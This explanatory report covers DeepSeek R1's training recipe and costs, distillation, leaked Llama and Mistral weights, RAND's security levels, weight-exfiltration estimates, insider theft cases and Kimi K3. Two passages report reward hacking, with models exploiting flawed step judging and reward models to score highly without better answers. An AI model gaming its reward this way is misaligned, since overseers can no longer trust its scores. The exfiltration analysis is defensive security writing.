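Knowing that a result is possible mainly helps a follower decide where to spend its money and how long to persist. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers got longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. A laboratory that did not know whether the approach could work might well have stopped after the small models failed, while one that had seen OpenAI's curves had a reason to try a bigger model. This is an inference, because DeepSeek has not said how far o1 influenced its decisions.

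The announcement did not describe the method, and DeepSeek tried at least two that failed. It first tried rewarding each reasoning step as well as the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the judging. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

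About four months passed between OpenAI's September announcement and R1's release, though DeepSeek may have started earlier, so the work itself may have taken longer. R1 matched the December 2024 version of o1 more closely in mathematics and programming than in science and general knowledge. It scored about the same on the AIME, a mathematics exam (79.8% to 79.2%), and came close in competitive programming, but it scored lower on graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%).

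### The recipe

DeepSeek published its method as a preprint in January 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature that September. A longer revision by the same researchers, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds the data, settings and costs.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but not fine-tuned. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, using problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably check them automatically.

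For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then works out how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to *A*. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting from a reference copy. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO needs no such model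 because it compares the answers with one another.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the base model must already be able to solve some of the problems at least occasionally. V3-Base started at 15.6% on the AIME. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million attempts, its score rose to 77.9% without anyone showing it how to reason. Its answers grew longer because longer working led to correct results more often, and words such as "wait" and "check" became more common as it began to recheck its own steps.

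DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. It reasoned well but was unpleasant to use, because it mixed English and Chinese and its working was hard to read. Four more stages turned the method into a product:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and its V3 model rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on this new model, with an added reward for staying in one language.
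3. It had the model from stage 2 answer a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable problems with reward models that score how helpful and harmless an answer is.

The table follows two scores through these stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests.

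| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The later stages made the model useful to ordinary people, but the first of them made it considerably worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek then had to repair. In stage 4, DeepSeek used the reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 learned to get high scores from them without giving better answers.

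Stage 3 is itself a kind of distillation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that DeepSeek fine-tuned the model from stage 2, but DeepSeek's own description of its settings says that it fine-tuned V3-Base. If DeepSeek's description is right, a fresh copy of the base model learned its reasoning from 800,000 written examples. Based on DeepSeek's averages, these examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, somewhat fewer than the 6.4 billion Epoch AI had estimated.

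### What R1 cost

The headlines about R1's cost used two different figures. The well-known $5.6 million is for the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. The second figure appeared only in the 2025 Nature version and covers the work of turning V3-Base into R1. DeepSeek counted the hours on its H800 chips, made by Nvidia, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Work | Chip hours | Cost |
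|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says in its subheading that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, but the article explains that this was on top of about $6 million for V3, the base model. More exactly, the reasoning stage cost $294,000 and V3 cost $5.6 million, so the reasoning stage was only 5% of the total of about $5.9 million. It was cheap because DeepSeek already had a strong base model.

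Both figures leave out much of what DeepSeek spent to become able to do this. They exclude failed experiments, such as the small models and the tree search, and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model before full-scale training. They also exclude salaries, and the Nature paper has more than 190 authors. The $2 an hour stands in for the cost of hardware, but DeepSeek needed 512 H800s working together for more than a week to train R1-Zero, and the United States had banned sales of that chip to China in 2023. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost, but it is probably several times the $5.9 million, because most of an AI laboratory's computing power normally goes into experiments.

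### Reinforcement learning and distillation on the same model

DeepSeek also directly compared two of the routes by training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, and the other only to imitate the 800,000 examples from stage 3. The last column of the table gives R1-Zero's scores, which show what reinforcement learning alone achieved on the much larger V3-Base.

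| Test | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 32B, distilled | V3-Base, reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 50.0% |

The distilled copy scored higher than the copy trained with reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on the AIME. Distillation also took far less computing from the student's developer, since reinforcement learning at this scale meant generating and checking more than 5 million attempts. The reinforcement learning had worked, because that copy performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. When a much stronger teacher is available, distillation is the better way to train a small model.

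This doesn't mean that a large laboratory should prefer distillation. The teacher here had about twenty times as many parameters as the student, so the student had much to gain. A company trying to match Claude or GPT with a model of similar size may have less to gain. The results of reinforcement learning also depend heavily on the base model. The same general method that took Qwen 32B to 47.0% on the AIME took V3-Base to 77.9%, which is higher than the distilled student's score. The student was also trained on R1's complete reasoning, which a company distilling through an API usually lacks.

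DeepSeek did not run the same experiment on a large model, but its stage scores allow a rough comparison. After stage 3, V3-Base had learned from written examples and scored 78.1% on the AIME, almost exactly what R1-Zero had reached by reinforcement learning alone. It was better than R1-Zero at programming and worse at science. The 26-point advantage therefore disappeared when teacher and student were the same size. This is only suggestive, because the examples included extra programming data and came from a model that had itself been through reinforcement learning, which someone has to do before there is anything to imitate.

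### The allegation that R1 copied OpenAI

This work would be less independent if DeepSeek had taken its reasoning examples from o1. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The US agencies made a similar claim in their 2026 advisory, though part of their list of models contradicts the release dates.

During the Nature review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They conceded an indirect influence, because V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

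Two researchers quoted in the article found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure it was true, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

DeepSeek supported this with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public, so the model could not have learned o1's reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, which was too recent for either model to have seen, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning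 without any of o1's text to imitate. The experiment does not show which data went into R1, and DeepSeek has not published R1's full training set.

The denial is also fairly narrow, because it covers only reasoning examples. R1's general training data reused part of the set that DeepSeek had assembled for V3, and in the reported reply DeepSeek does not say where all of that data came from. R1's reasoning most likely came mainly from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI's outputs helped with anything else.

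### Papers, people and cheaper training

In late 2024, a laboratory that wanted to build a reasoning model had OpenAI's results and a few hints. By February 2025, it also had a working algorithm, a list of approaches that had failed and a finished model for comparison. OpenAI's secrecy about the basic method lasted about four months, until DeepSeek chose to publish its own. A frontier developer can't control whether the first company to catch up will publish its methods.

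Scientific American quotes Sun as saying that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Tunstall said that others were applying the method to existing models and extending it beyond mathematics and code. Surveys now present R1's successive training stages as standard material.

Published methods still leave out much of what makes them work, so experienced staff matter. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with the older algorithm, the older one did considerably worse at the default setting in most open-source software. Changing that one setting brought it nearly level with GRPO. DeepSeek published that detail, but a laboratory learns hundreds of such things and writes down only some of them. Researchers who change jobs take this knowledge with them. That is legal as long as they do not also take documents or code, which can be theft of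 trade secrets.

The revised R1 paper marks five contributors as having left DeepSeek. The new addresses in the Nature version include three Chinese universities, a high school and the Hong Kong office of the trading firm Citadel Securities, and one author is listed as an individual researcher in Beijing. None of these is a rival AI developer. These contributors took expertise with them, but an author list isn't enough to tell how much of it reached competitors.

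Followers also benefit because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

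Even the fastest rate in that range is too slow to explain how closely the followers keep up. A tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 27 months at the central rate and 17 months at the fastest. Yet Chinese laboratories with perhaps a tenth of a leading American company's computing budget trail by only four to eight months. Part of the explanation may be that final training runs differ less in size than budgets do, because the leader also runs more experiments. The estimate may also understate efficiency gains since 2023, because it measures how well models predict text and predates reasoning models. Borrowed methods and distillation presumably explain the rest.

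Distillation also makes newer efficiency figures hard to interpret. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times the score of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It remained well behind in science, scoring 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%. The student was cheap to train only because DeepSeek had already paid for V3 and R1. Counting only the student's training makes the cost of mathematical ability appear to have fallen dramatically, and attributes to better algorithms savings that came from the teacher.

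### The ability to build the next model

Every student model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below R1 on every test DeepSeek reported. Filtering a teacher's answers or adding reinforcement learning can take a student further, but a student trained purely by imitation has no obvious way to go far beyond its teacher. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems isn't limited in this way, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. A laboratory that has all three can apply them to a stronger base model to make further progress.

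The laboratory also keeps the tools and knowledge it gained along the way, which don't come with a set of weights or a collection of Claude's answers. DeepSeek wrote software that generates answers on many machines, checks finished answers while generating others, and updates the model with the results. It turned more than 7,000 programming-contest problems into training tasks by writing its own tests, since the contest sites did not publish theirs. Its staff learned which reward models a language model would exploit, and how soon.

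In practice, the routes overlap. Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude to help write tasks and training environments, so a follower can now get some of this know-how through an API. It still needs people who can judge whether the environments are any good, and a training system to run them on. Independent research doesn't give a follower everything at once either. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and it was barely better than V3 at software engineering, because the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning there. DeepSeek said how it planned to fix both weaknesses in the next version. A company that had only distilled R1 would have inherited them, and would have had to build its own training system or wait for DeepSeek to release a better model.

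## Stolen and leaked model weights, from Llama to frontier systems

Someone who obtains a model's weights can use its capabilities without training another model on its outputs or running a research programme. The weights of a strong language model have twice reached the public against the developer's wishes. Neither leak is known to have begun with a break-in, and both developers had already given the files to selected outsiders.

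### The Llama and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, a link to the files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread quickly through torrents, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass it on, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. By the next day, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023), one user had the smallest model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which the best consumer cards already offered.

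LLaMA matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on benchmarks, and anyone with the files could run it unsupervised or fine-tune it for a new purpose. CyberScoop expected spam and disinformation to be easy to produce, but more specialised misuse to take a fair amount of skill. The licence restrained only people who cared about it, and anonymous downloaders had no reason to wait for Meta before sharing modified versions. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, reports that Stanford researchers fine-tuned a version called Alpaca to follow instructions but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

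VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta sent takedown requests after the leak, and that at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. Such requests can remove a public link but not a file on somebody's own disk, and the smallest LLaMA needed only a home computer to run. A report by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, suggests that legal requests have more effect on large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

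A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in a similar way in January 2024. A user posted "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests by users, it usually matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

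According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the leaked file was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model smaller and easier to run. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leaked copy but not recover it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites both episodes and counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

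### No confirmed theft of a current frontier model

By December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. An open leak would almost certainly be known, because publishing the file reveals the theft within a day or so, as happened with Llama. But a government that wanted the model for its own use would keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intruders also stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer may not know what it has lost.

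A developer that knows its weights were stolen may not tell anyone. Senator Banks (2026) wrote to nine companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the US government of security threats. He would have had little reason to ask the second question if prompt notification were already routine.

Early statements about a breach can also be incomplete. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 and said it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). But UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, says the investigation of that breach found access to partially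 built models. If so, the company's first statement was wrong. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the intruders in a second breach, on 24 October, obtained datasets and other AI-related data. None of these reports mentions the weights of a frontier model.

Many of the attackers who came to light in 2026 wanted free use of a model rather than its weights. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, several involving stolen access keys. Thieves used one key for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, according to Infobae. In March, thieves stole a key from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and ran up about $600,000 in usage over three weeks. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) says that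 METR didn't notice at once because its normal usage was so high. In May, other attackers tried to reach frontier models through METR's systems. METR found no evidence that they had obtained non-public data, and it disclosed both incidents only later in the year.

The distillation campaigns are also evidence that some of the possible thieves didn't have stolen weights. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba would have had little reason to run its campaign if it already had Claude's weights. A government could still have stolen the weights and kept them from its own companies, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say much about secret thefts by states. The most reasonable conclusion is that no frontier model has leaked openly and that the leading Chinese laboratories probably weren't working from stolen copies of Claude in mid-2026.

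### What a thief gains and lacks

A stolen copy has all the original's abilities from the start, along with any hidden traits. The thief can remove its refusals and use it unmonitored. RAND names only two other things a thief needs to use the model: computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can memorize it. A thief may also be able to work it out from the weights.

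A copy of the weights is a better teacher than any API account because its owner can record the model's complete reasoning and use white-box distillation. It is also cheaper. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than $5 per million tokens, under a fifth of Anthropic's later list price for Claude Opus output. At $5 per million, generating the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the February campaigns would cost $750,000 to $2 million. A current frontier model might cost more to run, but the owner of the copy would face no account bans or usage limits.

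A laboratory with its own training system could also use the weights as a starting point for further training. A thief who obtained a strong base model, like the one DeepSeek used to build R1, would skip the expensive part of training. However, most copies on a developer's servers would be finished models, and it is less clear how much additional training would improve those.

Running the copy takes serious hardware. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters and each takes up four bits, the smallest units of digital storage:

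- 2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The weights alone would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. A state or a large laboratory could easily get this hardware, but a small criminal group would probably have to rent it, and the company that owned it might notice. The thief also needs software that divides the model among the chips and keeps them all in use.

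A stolen copy of a model's weights receives none of the developer's later improvements, so its value falls as newer models come out. Having the weights also doesn't give a follower the know-how to build a successor, so one that relied on theft alone would have to steal again for each new generation.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives developers and governments a common scale for security against weight theft. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" by their skill, money, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. Each also has a matching security level, so a developer at level 3 should be able to stop attackers of the third class and below.

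| Security level | Strongest attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to obtain weights and asked how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with basic security. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, and these determine much of the difference between level 3 and the levels above it. The list includes distillation because the study covered imitating a model as well as copying its weights.

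The experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the judgements behind the upper half of the scale are less certain. RAND also thinks it may have underestimated the threat, because it could not include methods that security experts do not yet know about, and because a state that has developed tools for one operation can reuse them cheaply in the next. Most experts agreed that insiders are a major source of risk, and RAND's third class includes disgruntled employees as well as professional criminals.

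*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the RAND report, calls the measures recommended for each security level preliminary. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, defines the highest level as protection that could plausibly defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

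### How well developers protect their weights

Developers disclose much more about their security efforts than about how well those efforts work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had strengthened its security mainly against non-state attackers and that its security standard did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. The standard is closest to RAND's level 3, although Anthropic uses its own scale. CNAS says that US companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes against insider threats, but it does not measure how well either works.

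Accounts from inside OpenAI are less reassuring. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published by The Indian Express in November 2026, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that staff had warned executives and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders cannot give up speed for security, even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

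OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection. One of the newspaper's sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. That could mean that OpenAI now takes the problem seriously, or that its security needed a lot of fixing.

This evidence is not enough to assign a company to a RAND level. The complaints about OpenAI concern access to research and code more than weights, and some describe the company as it was years ago. But RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security would take far more investment than developers were on course to make, and developers have published nothing since that gives outsiders good reason to believe any of them could stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

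### How long a model takes to leave

The sheer size of a frontier model helps its defenders. If a thief has to send the file out over a network, a limit on outbound traffic slows the theft and gives the developer more time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this with a fixed probability *p* that the developer detects the intruder on any given day. If the transfer takes *T* days, the chance that it finishes unnoticed is

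*(1 − p)ᵀ*

The table applies this to the 1.4-terabyte model. It assumes that the thief can use the whole connection without interruption and that *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 11.2 trillion bits | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.1 hours | over 99% |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 88% |
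| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 27% |

A limit makes a great difference only if it is tight. The same model stored at 16 bits per parameter would take four times as long to send.

How tight the limit can be depends on how much data customers need. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives about ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day. At six bytes per word, that is 30 kilobytes, so a million users receive 30 gigabytes a day, an average of less than 3 megabits per second. Sending the stolen file at that rate would take 47 days. A service with 100 million users needs a hundred times as much capacity, which is enough to send the file in about 11 hours. A single limit for an entire data centre would therefore protect a popular model poorly. It would be better to limit each group of machines separately, according to the number of customers it serves. Images, voice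 and video require looser limits.

Brown and colleagues also found that a thief willing to do some retraining afterwards could compress the weights much further than usual. This might cut the transfer time from months to days, although they tested the method on small models and extrapolated to larger ones.

### Other defences

Compression makes outbound limits less effective, so developers also need other protections. One is inference verification, which checks that the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. This makes it harder to disguise other data as answers, and it works best when the developer also limits total traffic. The measures Anthropic announced in 2025 included limits on outbound data.

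Neither measure would have prevented the Llama or Mistral leaks, because the developers had sent the files to outsiders. They also would not stop an employee who could walk out with a storage device. Limiting how many people and places have a copy matters more for these risks. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free read access to its weights. An engineer can send the model requests and measure its answers through an interface that does not allow copying. Keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them also makes a theft or leak easier to investigate.

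Brown and colleagues tested a watermark placed in the weights themselves, unlike the text watermark in Sander's distillation study. They found it cheap and reasonably robust, and they consider it the most promising of the three defences they examined in detail. After a theft, a developer that finds a suspicious model in circulation could use the watermark to show where it came from. This might support a prosecution or deter a company that hoped to sell the model publicly, but it would do little to deter a state that kept the model secret.

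### Stealing know-how instead

Limits on outbound data transfers cannot protect an idea, because a few lines of code or a glance at a screen can be enough to give away a valuable method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A developer can lock away a weights file, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

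The best-documented theft of this kind was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors' figures for the number of files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. None of this was a trained model.

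While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Such files could supply some of what stolen weights lack, because they concern the systems used to train the next model. A follower would still need to find the chips, engineers and training methods.

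In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as proof that he had stolen for China's benefit. On 20 August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had thrown out all seven espionage convictions. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions remained.

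On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is good evidence that an employee stole valuable AI know-how and hoped to use it in China, but poor evidence that the Chinese government directed him.

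In August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, but at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Ding kept uploading files for almost a year and still worked at Google seven months after the last upload, and a more careful thief might have avoided detection for longer.

OpenAI may also have had an insider case. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer at the time of the alleged offence, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. No court has yet tested the charge. According to the Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The newspaper's sources also said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could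 see the technical details of many projects, the kind of exposure that worries Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing a method among teams so that few people know all of it. The first two of their five levels mostly extend normal company security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate networks and closer checks on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation. The top two levels would also slow the research they protect, since researchers who cannot discuss their work freely are less likely to spot one another's mistakes.

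## Kimi K3 and the open release of model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the strongest open model, in July 2026, 11 days after launching it. The US government says that Moonshot built K3 partly by distilling Claude, while Moonshot credits its own designs. If the government is right, the open release also spread capability that Moonshot had gained through distillation.

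Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) confirmed that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot had published them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. It can take in about a million tokens at once.

### How K3 compared with the best closed models

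The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models Moonshot tested. These scores come from the model card that accompanied the weights on Hugging Face:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
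| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

Moonshot ran K3 at its highest effort setting and chose which tests to report. Anthropic's safeguards also affected some of the comparisons. When Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, so K3's lead there may be weak evidence of which model is better at long software projects.

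Outside tests put K3 close to the frontier in some areas and well behind it in others. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, K3 scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for coding the front end, the part of a program that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 was far behind in mathematics and, in a British test, in cyber skills.

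In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and most likely six. He cited a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 was impressive, but its lag was still within the four to eight months found in earlier comparisons.

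K3 was expensive for an open model. Fortune (2026) gives its price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute. K3 tends to use many tokens, which reduces its price advantage over Fable. On one word-puzzle test that thezvi cites, K3 cost more to run than Fable.

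### The dispute over how Moonshot built it

On 22 July, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably for training.

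Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot had not publicly responded to either accusation when the weights came out five days later, Digital Trends reported in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

Moonshot had given its own explanation at launch, before the accusation. It credited better training methods and data, and three changes to the model's design:

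- **Kimi Delta Attention.** In an ordinary language model, each token looks back at every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, the model instead updates a running summary of fixed size, and the work grows only in proportion to the length. The other 24 layers still look back at everything.
- **Attention Residuals.** A layer normally receives the sum of what all earlier layers produced. In K3, it can give more weight to the earlier results that are useful to it.
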